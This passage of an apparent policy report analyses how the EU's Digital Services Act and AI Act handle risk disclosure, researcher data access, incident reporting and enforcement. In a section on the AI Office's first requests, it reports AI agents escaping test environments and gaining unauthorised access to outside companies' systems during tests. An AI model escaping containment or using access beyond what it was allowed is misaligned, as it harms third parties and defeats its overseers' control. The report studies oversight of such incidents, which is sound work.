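| **Applies** | Already | Already | From December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (products) |

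### Users and people affected by decisions

When a platform removes a post, it must tell the user why and whether it used automated means. This helps the user contest that decision, but it does not show what share of posts in the user's language the platform wrongly removes.

From December 2027, an employer that uses a CV-sorting tool will have to tell applicants that it does. A rejected applicant will also be able to ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision. The employer can explain only what it understands, which depends largely on what the tool's provider has disclosed.

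### Deployers and developers

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that cover:

- the intended purpose, and known circumstances in which use could create risks
- the accuracy the provider measured, and what could reduce it
- where appropriate, how well the system works for specific groups of people
- the input data it needs, and how to interpret its output
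- the human oversight measures, maintenance and logs

The words "where appropriate" allow disclosures to omit important information, such as lower accuracy for a particular group. Suppose a hiring tool is 92% accurate overall but only 70% accurate for the 5% of applicants with foreign qualifications. An employer who sees only the overall figure has no reason to check those applications more carefully.

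The provider of a general-purpose model must give developers who build on it enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do, but does not have to share its assessment of systemic risk. A recruitment firm building on the model may therefore learn which inputs it accepts but not what the provider's tests for bias found.

### Authorities

Platforms submit their full risk assessments without being asked. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. If a model has systemic risk, the documentation includes evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing.

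Signatories of the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a framework document, which explains how they assess risks and decide whether to accept them, and a Model Report for each model. The Model Report is due by release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider sends an interim version first. Signatories may not redact either document for commercial reasons.

The provider of a high-risk system will only have to keep the system's documentation for ten years and hand it over on request. To obtain it, an authority therefore has to know that the system exists and have some reason to ask.

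### Public reports: late and redacted

Article 42 of the DSA requires platforms to publish their audit report within three months of receiving it, along with their response to it, their risk assessment and their safeguards. Since the audit comes after the assessment, the public can wait a long time to see the assessment. X sent the Commission its first assessment in September 2023 and published it on 27 November 2024, more than fourteen months later. Some platforms publish earlier, as the DSA allows.

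A platform may remove information from the public version if it is confidential or if publishing it would create significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The platform must explain the removals to the Commission and the national regulator, which receive the full text. The business news site PYMNTS, citing a review of the 2025 reports, says some platforms redacted key figures on content moderation.

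Published figures can lack context. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this covers all the AI-generated videos on the platform. TikTok would have missed about 5% of them if there were 80 million, and about 75% if there were 300 million.

### The Ombudsman case

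In September 2023, two weeks after X filed its first assessment, a journalist tried to get around the delay by asking the Commission for a copy under the EU's law on public access to documents. The Commission refused, first to protect X's commercial interests and later also to protect its investigation of X. It relied on a *general presumption* of non-disclosure, which lets an EU institution refuse access to a whole category of documents without examining the one requested.

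He complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Commission argued that its DSA files are similar to merger and state aid files, for which EU courts have accepted such presumptions. It added that public reactions could interfere with the auditors' work. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025) rejected the comparison because the DSA requires platforms to publish these reports even during an investigation, so the reports cannot be confidential in their entirety.

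By then X had published a redacted version, and the journalist considered the redactions excessive. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission examine the report itself, including the redacted parts, and release as much as possible.

The Commission declined, arguing that if X did not respond to a consultation, officials would have to judge for themselves which passages were too sensitive to release. It also called the interest in checking whether platforms comply private. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) responds that institutions must always make their own assessment, and that the risks of very large platforms clearly concern the public. The Ombudsman closed the case in May 2026 with a finding of maladministration, which does not bind the Commission.

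The Ombudsman has the better argument. The risk that officials will misjudge a sensitive passage justifies consulting X about it, but not withholding every page. Because of the refusal, no outsider has tested X's redactions, which the Commission said it had not contested. The Commission has since written the presumption into its general rules on access to documents. Challenges to those rules were pending before the EU's General Court when the Ombudsman made her recommendation.

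### Whether the published figures are right

Platforms also publish moderation figures twice a year and send a statement of reasons for each restriction to the Commission's public database. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined how the auditors of 19 services verified this information in the first round of audits.

Most auditors read documents, interviewed staff and compared samples from the published reports with internal records, and they found errors. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own counting method to its internal data and got different numbers from the published ones. Booking.com had misstated how many orders it received from national authorities. LinkedIn had not documented how it produced its figures, so its auditor could not confirm them. Only 12 of the 19 services fully met the basic reporting duty.

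Few auditors systematically compared the reports with the database. X reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, yet none of its statements in the database reported the use of automated means. Its auditor still found that X had met its duty to submit statements. Both sources are public, so anyone could have spotted the conflict.

Zornetta proposes making such comparisons routine, which would also cover smaller platforms that submit statements but need no audit. This improvement would take little effort and would reveal inconsistencies, but it would not show which figure is wrong or detect a removal that a platform left out of both sources. Auditors would still have to check samples from the platform's internal logs.

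Platforms must report the accuracy of their moderation for each official EU language, but Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube did not. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether moderation works as well in Maltese as in English.

### What the public learns about AI

Article 49 will require providers to register high-risk systems for most Annex III uses in a public EU database. An entry describes the system's purpose, the data it uses and how it works, and usually includes the instructions for deployers. It does not include the provider's risk assessment or test results. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can see, and systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally. AI in regulated products does not have to be in the database.

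Public bodies must also register their use of these systems, with a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment. A resident could find out that the city council uses a CV-sorting tool and what harms the council expects from it. A supermarket using the same tool would not have to register its use.

A provider that judges its Annex III system not to be high-risk must register it too. Otherwise, a regulator or campaigner might never learn that the provider had exempted its own system. The Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty in November 2025, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in the 2026 amendment. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists changes to the registration requirement among the amendment's effects, so the duty survives in altered form.

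All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This helps copyright holders more than people concerned about systemic risk. Under the Code, signatories also publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

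A summary could state that the risk of attacks on hospitals is acceptable without giving the measured success rate of 3%, the safety margin of 1 percentage point or the limit of 5%. Readers would then have no way to judge the provider's conclusion.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data for studying systemic risks. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as a searchable collection of posts. For internal data, they need approval from a national regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator, sets out seven conditions. Applicants must:

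1. belong to a research organisation
2. be independent of commercial interests
3. disclose their funding
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential
5. request only data that is necessary and proportionate
6. study systemic risks or the measures against them
7. publish their results free of charge

The regulator in the platform's home country decides whether researchers get access and, if so, sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or confidential information. Under a 2025 European Union regulation, platforms can suggest how researchers should access each kind of data, for example in a secure facility, but the regulator decides.

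The procedure for giving vetted researchers access to data has started slowly. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened in October 2025. After about 80 working days, the team's application failed five of the seven conditions, including proof of researcher status and data security, although two members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

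Strict conditions are reasonable when the data may include private messages or the behaviour of children. But the wait of 80 working days, nearly a third of a working year, ended in a refusal. A study that starts this late can hardly inform the platform's next yearly assessment. Regulators are now writing guidance that should at least prevent avoidable mistakes.

The Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, partly for obstructing access to public data. The decision also covered the "deceptive design" of X's blue checkmark, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On* (2026).

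### What weight the findings carry

The DSA does not expressly require a platform to act on outside research or explain why it disagrees. If researchers found, for example, that new teenage accounts see four times as many videos about extreme dieting after a week on a platform, Article 35 would require safeguards only if the platform itself had identified the risk. The recital on using the best scientific information is not binding, and auditors may consider research but do not have to.

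Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to identify their risks diligently. Liesenfeld (2024), in *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA*, reasons that a platform arguably fails to do so if it ignores an independent study with good evidence of a risk. For her, this holds only if the platform had a fair chance to find the study and the study provides enough evidence of a probable link between the service and the harm.

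No one has to prove that the harm has already occurred, because a risk is about what may happen. Even a single study can oblige the platform to investigate, and it should do so faster if the possible harm is severe. The platform can still reject the findings if it gives reasons. In the dieting example, it could repeat the test with its own data and explain why it got a different result, but it could not leave the risk out of its assessment.

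This reading is convincing because Article 40 would achieve little if platforms could ignore the results. Researchers can meet the first condition by sending the company their study. Enforcement is less certain, because the Commission chooses whether to open a case. Studies based only on public data can count as much, though researchers have no duty to publish them.

The Code gives outside findings a clearer effect on AI providers, because a researcher's discovery can trigger a signatory's duty to reassess its model.

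### No right of access for AI research

The AI Act has no general counterpart to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Outsiders can still test some AI products without a legal right of access, since anyone can send prompts to a public chatbot. In some ways a chatbot is easier to study than a feed that depends on each user's history. But outsiders cannot see how people use it, what the company's internal tests found or how the model behaves without safeguards. The Code's access for independent evaluators only partly covers behavior without safeguards, and it applies only to signatories.

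Suppose a provider estimates that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A researcher who sends it 10,000 medical questions can measure how often it answers them badly. To check the provider's estimate, the researcher would also need to know what real users ask, which only the provider can see. A vetted researcher could request comparable data from a platform.

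Hiring tools are even harder for outsiders to test, because providers sell them to employers. If a tool shortlists 20% of men and 18% of equally qualified women, an outsider would have to send employers about 6,000 applications from each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The provider could make the same comparison on its own computers in an afternoon.

Researchers can buy a ladder and load it until it breaks, but much high-risk AI is available only to employers, banks or the police. That is a reason to give researchers a right of access to providers' files, although product safety law does not normally do so for manufacturers' files. A six-person firm could struggle to answer researchers' requests, so lawmakers could limit the right to large providers, as the DSA does.

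The DSA fills part of the gap when an AI service is itself large enough. In notes from a research conference, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports that ChatGPT has been designated a very large search engine. Researchers can therefore use Article 40 to study its systemic risks, but they have no such right for a less popular chatbot with the same abilities.

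### Which reasons for secrecy hold

Companies give three main reasons for confidentiality. Disclosure could help attackers break into their systems (security), give competitors valuable knowledge (trade secrets), or help people evade safeguards and cause harm (misuse). Each reason is convincing for only some of the information.

| Information | Best reason for secrecy | What the company could still publish |
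|---|---|---|
| A platform's risk ratings and the measured effect of its safeguards | Usually none | Nearly everything, including failures |
| Rules for detecting illegal content | Misuse: drug sellers would switch to new code words | Error rates for each language |
| Details of a ranking algorithm | Trade secrets, and misuse by spammers | The main criteria and their measured effects |
| Tests of a model's dangerous abilities | Misuse of the prompts and methods that worked | The success rate, safety margin and limit |
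| Protection of a model's parameters | Security | The kinds of attacker it should withstand |
| Instructions for a hiring tool | Weak, because every customer receives them | All of them |

Publishing test results can sometimes be dangerous. If a provider reported that its model was unusually good at one step in making a pathogen, the report could show attackers which model to use. The provider could instead publish a result for the whole category of risk and give the details only to the AI Office. A security reason for withholding details can also stop applying, for example once the provider has repaired the flaw, so delaying publication may be as safe as never publishing.

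Reasons for keeping information from the public do not always justify keeping it from researchers or authorities. A recital of the DSA states that platforms' commercial interests should not be grounds for refusing vetted researchers the data they need. Researchers can examine a ranking algorithm in a secure facility without publishing its code. The AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, so a provider has little reason to withhold its trade secrets from them.

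## What authorities can do after a self-assessment

A company assesses its product before most people have used it, so its estimate of the remaining risk is partly a forecast. Incidents and complaints after release show how accurate the forecast was. Authorities can then question the company, test the product, order changes and impose fines. The Commission can already do this to platforms and to providers of general-purpose models, but authorities will have little basis for using their powers over high-risk systems until December 2027.

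### Monitoring by the provider

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's mark-up replaces the template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

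Providers are often the only ones who can see a pattern in a system's errors. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants with a disability and 4% of other qualified applicants. An employer with 25 qualified disabled applicants a year would wrongly reject about three of them, instead of the one expected at the 4% rate, and that difference could easily be chance. Across 200 such employers, the provider would see about 600 wrongful rejections instead of 200, a difference too large to put down to chance.

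The provider can find the pattern only if employers send it their data, and an employer rarely learns that someone it rejected was qualified. The provider also needs to know which applicants have a disability, which again raises the conflict between privacy and testing for bias. A monitoring plan that relies on customers to report problems would probably miss this pattern.

### Serious incidents

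Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Code of Practice adds deadlines for its signatories.

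| Incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which affects people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's parameters | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

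These are the deadlines for a first report, which may be incomplete. Under the Code, the provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before telling the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

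The reporting deadlines work best for sudden harm. If software that prioritises emergency calls fails, somebody will notice the same day. Discrimination by a hiring tool can also be a serious incident, but the 15 days start only when the provider or the employer becomes aware of it. A provider that monitors carelessly may never become aware of the discrimination, and so may never have to report it.

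Article 73 also leaves out near misses. Suppose a triage system puts a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue. If a nurse notices in time and moves the patient forward, nobody suffers serious harm and the provider does not have to report the error, even though the same error could kill someone at another hospital the next day.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the AI Act, such as a rejected applicant, can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 without proving personal harm. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work, and the article gives the complainant no right to a decision on the case.

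Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. They may be the first outsiders to notice a flaw, though a small firm that depends on one model may hesitate to accuse its supplier. The EU's whistleblower law protects employees and contractors who report breaches.

The AI Office has opened a channel for each of these groups, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its public complaint tool covers only matters under the AI Office's sole authority, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A complaint about an ordinary hiring tool will have to go to a national authority.

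### Three powers over high-risk systems

National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that takes unsafe toys and appliances off the market, will enforce most of the high-risk rules. They can demand a provider's documentation and its training and testing data. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have failed. If an investigation stalls because the authority cannot get information about the underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority and ask it to organise tests.

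| Power | Situation | What the authority can require |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 80** | The provider wrongly decided that its system was not high-risk | Compliance with the high-risk rules |
| **Article 79** | The system presents a risk and breaks the rules | Correction, withdrawal or recall |
| **Article 82** | The system follows the rules and still presents a risk | Measures that remove the risk |

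**Reclassifying a system.** A provider might use the exception in Article 6(3) for a tool it says only converts CVs to a standard layout. If an authority finds the tool in the EU database and suspects that it also ranks candidates, the authority can examine it. If the tool turns out to be high-risk, the provider must make it comply with the rules by a date the authority sets.

Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misses that date, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. Intent is hard to prove, so a provider that claims an honest mistake may lose little by trying the exception first, apart from the cost of complying later. It is therefore important for authorities to check the database regularly instead of waiting for complaints.

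Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate its compliance with the whole Act. If the system fails, the company must correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, or within a shorter period if product law sets one. Withdrawal stops further sales, while recall applies to systems that customers already have and, for software, can mean switching the system off.

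If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Suppose the Spanish authority bans a hiring tool and notifies the others on 1 March. If nobody objects by 1 June, the ban counts as justified and authorities elsewhere must also act. If another country or the Commission objects, the Commission has until 1 September to decide. The tool could therefore remain on sale in France for six months after Spain bans it.

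Following a harmonised standard does not fully protect the provider. Article 79 lists shortcomings in the standard among the possible causes of a failure. If they are the cause, the Commission must start the procedure for challenging the standard.

Article 82 goes furthest because it covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement. If an authority evaluates such a system and concludes that it still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company to remove that risk. The Commission then decides whether the measure is justified.

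Every high-risk system has some residual risk, so the meaning of "presents a risk" matters. The AI Act takes the term from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, where it means a potential for harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's intended purpose. Under Article 9, the provider judges what is acceptable, but the authority makes that judgment again under Article 82 and can reach a different conclusion.

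Article 82 could apply to the hiring tool that ten employers share. Its provider may have tested it properly, followed the standard and kept wrongful rejections at 0.4%, within the provider's own limit. An authority could still object that the tool wrongly rejects the same 400 people at all ten employers, an outcome that no employer intended and no individual requirement clearly forbids.

Article 82 makes the law less predictable for providers, because a company can comply with every rule and still have to change its product. But compliance depends largely on criteria the provider sets, and for most systems no authority approves those criteria in advance. Without Article 82, a provider could defend a dangerous system by showing that it met a lenient limit the provider had set.

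Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €30,000, so it should worry far more about losing its only product. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority, and €35 million or 7% for using a banned form of AI.

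The amendment gave the AI Office wider powers over the systems for which it has sole authority. It can inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions. If a national authority asks the Office to look into such a system, the Office has four months to announce whether it will use its powers.

### Powers over general-purpose models

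The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. It has four main powers:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The provider must hand over its documentation and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** The Commission can test a model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.
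3. **Request measures (Article 93).** It can ask the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Impose a fine (Article 101).** The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores one of its "requests". Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is enough for a fine, and the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

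The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt the Commission to act by sending a formal alert about a model. A simple majority of its members must approve the alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. The European Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's parameters and the computers that run it. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the evaluation, so that the provider can't see which questions the evaluators ask and prepare the model for them. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and must take into account any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous year.

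This is much deeper access than platform auditors have obtained, and it could settle questions that documents alone do not. For example, if a provider reported that its model succeeds in 3% of attacks on hospital networks, the Commission's evaluators could repeat the test without the safeguards and with more attempts and better tools, and might find a success rate of 8%.

Article 93 is less carefully drafted. The Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to withdrawing a model, a far more drastic step. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU measures must be proportionate.

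The implementing regulation also lets the Commission temporarily block a model before opening proceedings if the matter is urgent and there appears to be an infringement. This power is useful because a full evaluation could take months. But the AI Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures. A provider could argue that the Commission has used an implementing regulation to give itself a power the legislature did not grant, and the argument is serious enough that a court may have to decide it.

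### The AI Office's first requests

Before August 2026, the AI Office could only talk to providers. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, describes a year of support and "technical compliance dialogues". Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The document was titled "Simple request for information". Answering a simple request is voluntary for AI systems under the AI Office's sole authority, but Article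 91 makes no such exception for models.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over these incidents. According to Constantin's account of that report, both had handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent its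 requests because it found those documents insufficient. Virkkunen did not name any companies.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. If so, the EU depended on the company to disclose it. By 31 July, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

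On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

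These questions are sensible, but asking them uses only the first of the four powers. Three civil society groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament, have urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The Commission could already begin an evaluation, because Article 92 allows one to investigate a systemic risk even if nobody has yet shown a breach. An immediate fine would be premature, since the Commission first has to establish what happened and which duty was breached.

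### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. On a strict reading, if a company lost control of an unreleased model, the EU could do nothing under the Act until the company tried to sell it.

The first of three replies depends on whether one of the two OpenAI models involved was already on sale in the EU when the incident happened. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) identifies that model as the company's flagship. If it was already on sale, the test did not take place "prior to" its release, and the exclusion does not apply to it.

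Another reply relies on Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. Lawmakers are unlikely to have included that word if nothing that happens during development could matter. A provider could answer that Article 55 applies only to providers of models already on the market, and that "development" means further development of those models.

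The weakest reply relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, such as trying a hiring tool on actual applicants. An agent that escapes and breaks into a real company has real effects, but the escape is not a planned trial.

The exclusion probably protects a company from a fine for an accident with a model it had never released, but it gives much less protection against the Commission's questions. The companies have also released models with systemic risk, and a failure to contain one model is evidence about the security and testing of the others. The Commission can ask about that evidence to assess whether the released models comply.

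The gap still matters because loss of control, one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, can happen before a product launch. Legal duties tied to placing a product on the market suit hiring tools, which harm nobody until an employer uses them, but are much less suitable for an agent that can attack other companies from inside a laboratory.

### Powers over platforms

The Commission also has sole authority over the systemic-risk duties of very large platforms. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the 3% for AI models under Article 101 of the AI Act.

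A case usually starts with requests for information. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings, interview people, inspect premises and order access to data and algorithms. It then sends the platform its preliminary findings, and the platform can reply before any decision. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures.

The platform can also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, they become binding and the case closes without a finding of breach. Commitments often change the service faster than a long dispute would, but they leave the meaning of the law unsettled, so other platforms learn less from the case. The Commission can reopen the case if the platform breaks its commitments.

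A platform that has breached one of the special duties for very large platforms comes under *enhanced supervision*. It must draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of how it carries out the plan. The European Board for Digital Services gives an opinion on the plan, and the Commission decides whether it is good enough. The Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for a continuing breach.

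Knoke, Riede and colleagues note in *DSA decoded #1* that, in addition to any action by the Commission, users and consumer organisations can bring private actions to enforce the DSA. These actions are more likely to succeed if they rely on a concrete duty, such as giving reasons for removing a post, than if they claim that a platform underestimated its effect on public debate.

### Which DSA decisions concern systemic risk

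Press reports often treat every DSA case as a test of systemic risk management, but many cases rest on other duties. The main early decisions and preliminary findings show the difference:

| Date | Platform | Step | Systemic-risk duties (Articles 34 and 35)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | TikTok | Binding commitment to withdraw TikTok Lite's rewards programme | Yes |
| June 2025 | AliExpress | Binding commitments on illegal products, traders, advertising and data access | Partly |
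| June 2025 | AliExpress | Preliminary finding that it underestimated the risk of illegal products | Yes |
| July 2025 | Temu | Preliminary finding that its risk assessment was inadequate | Yes |
| December 2025 | X | Fine of €120 million | No |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Binding commitments on its advertising archive | No |

The TikTok Lite case is the clearest example of how Article 34 is enforced. The app had a programme that rewarded users for watching videos and liking posts, and the Commission suspected that TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first assessing whether it was addictive, especially for children. TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU and promised not to bring it back. The Commission closed the case less than four months after opening it, partly because it was simple to ask whether TikTok had assessed the risk before the launch.

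In the Temu case, the Commission examined the quality of the assessment more closely. It objected that Temu had relied on general industry information instead of data from its own marketplace. The Commission's test purchases suggested that shoppers were very likely to encounter unsafe products, such as baby toys. A regulator can thus challenge a low risk rating with its own evidence, which auditors seldom did.

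Loyens & Loeff count two DSA fines. The one on X concerns the design of its blue checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. X had 90 working days to submit an action plan on the archive and data access. The Commission has separately pursued X's compliance with its systemic-risk duties, including in proceedings on its chatbot, Grok.

It is easier to prove that an advertising archive lacks required information than that a platform's safeguards are unreasonable. Cases under Article 35 also need evidence of what the platform could have done instead, and the platform holds most of it. The AliExpress case shows how long this can take. According to the European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, the Commission sent two requests for information, in November 2023 and January 2024, before opening proceedings in March 2024. It issued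 its preliminary finding fifteen months later. In that time AliExpress had to complete another yearly risk assessment without a decision on whether the previous one had been good enough.

### Whether regulators have enough people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, Stan reported days before the Commission gained its powers. Virkkunen gave slightly different figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, saying that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office.

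The unit has 36 people for more than 30 companies, or roughly one each. If only 5 to 15 of those providers have systemic-risk duties, as the drafters of the Code assumed, it has between two and seven people for each of them. That is enough to read Model Reports and ask good questions, but probably too few to run several deep evaluations at once, particularly if each covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Outside experts can help, but the office's staff still have to choose the tests and judge the results.

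The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers themselves declare. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about computing power and test results. Verifying claims is a better use of new staff than checking more documents, because a well-written report does not show that a model is safe.

Funding is less of a problem for supervising platforms, because very large platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee towards its costs under the DSA. The AI Act has no such general fee for model providers, although the AI Office can recover costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems under its sole authority. A fee for providers of models with systemic risk would be a simple way to let the AI Office grow with the industry.

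National authorities were further behind. The deadline for telling the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact was 2 August 2025, but only 8 of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026, 高 reports, citing the European Parliament's research service. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the other countries time to catch up. Each authority will also need people who can test a hiring tool, and companies and the AI Office will be competing to hire them.

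Capacity matters most for Articles 79, 80 and 82, because an authority has to find a suspicious system before it can use any of them. If a country had 2,000 high-risk systems on its market and its authority could examine 20 a year, chosen at random, each system would have a 1% chance of being examined in a given year. Incident reports, complaints and the EU database can help the authority find worse cases, but a provider that neither looks for problems nor reports them may still escape attention for years.

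## AI built into large platforms, where both laws apply

When a social network adds a chatbot, two sets of risk duties can apply to the same software. The network must assess the chatbot's effects under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and the provider of the underlying model may have to assess the model under Article 55 of the AI Act. Sometimes a single corporate group has to do both. The EU tried to limit the overlap in Recital 118 of the AI Act's preamble.

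### Recital 118 step by step

The recital, in the wording of ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118 AI Act*, works in four steps:

1. A company builds an AI model or system into a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated under the DSA.
2. The DSA's risk rules then cover the AI as part of the service, including its possible misuse.
3. The "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act count as fulfilled.
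4. This presumption fails if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

Read literally, the presumption starts as soon as the DSA's rules apply to the service, whether or not the company obeys them. A platform that never assessed its chatbot would then be presumed to satisfy the AI Act even though it had ignored its duty under the DSA. *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024) takes the more sensible view that the presumption applies only once the company has complied with its DSA duties.

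The word "corresponding" limits the presumption to AI Act duties that have a counterpart in the DSA. The DSA imposes its own duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so those parts of Article 55 have one. The DSA has no real counterpart to the duty to protect a model's parameters from theft, or to the AI Act's requirements on training data and conformity assessment for high-risk systems. If a very large professional network offers employers a tool that ranks applicants, its yearly DSA report cannot replace the tool's technical documentation.

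The presumption fails when a risk falls outside the DSA. According to *AI Act and DSA* (Karathanasis, 2025), these include risks that come from the model itself, whatever service it runs in, such as misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and help with dangerous tasks. Harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the Code of Practice, overlaps heavily with the risks to elections and public debate that the DSA covers. Biological weapons are harder to classify. A provider could argue that "public security" in Article 34 covers them, but the DSA deals with risks from a service, and someone who steals the model or buys access elsewhere never uses the platform. An agent that escapes from a developer's laboratory doesn't involve the platform either.

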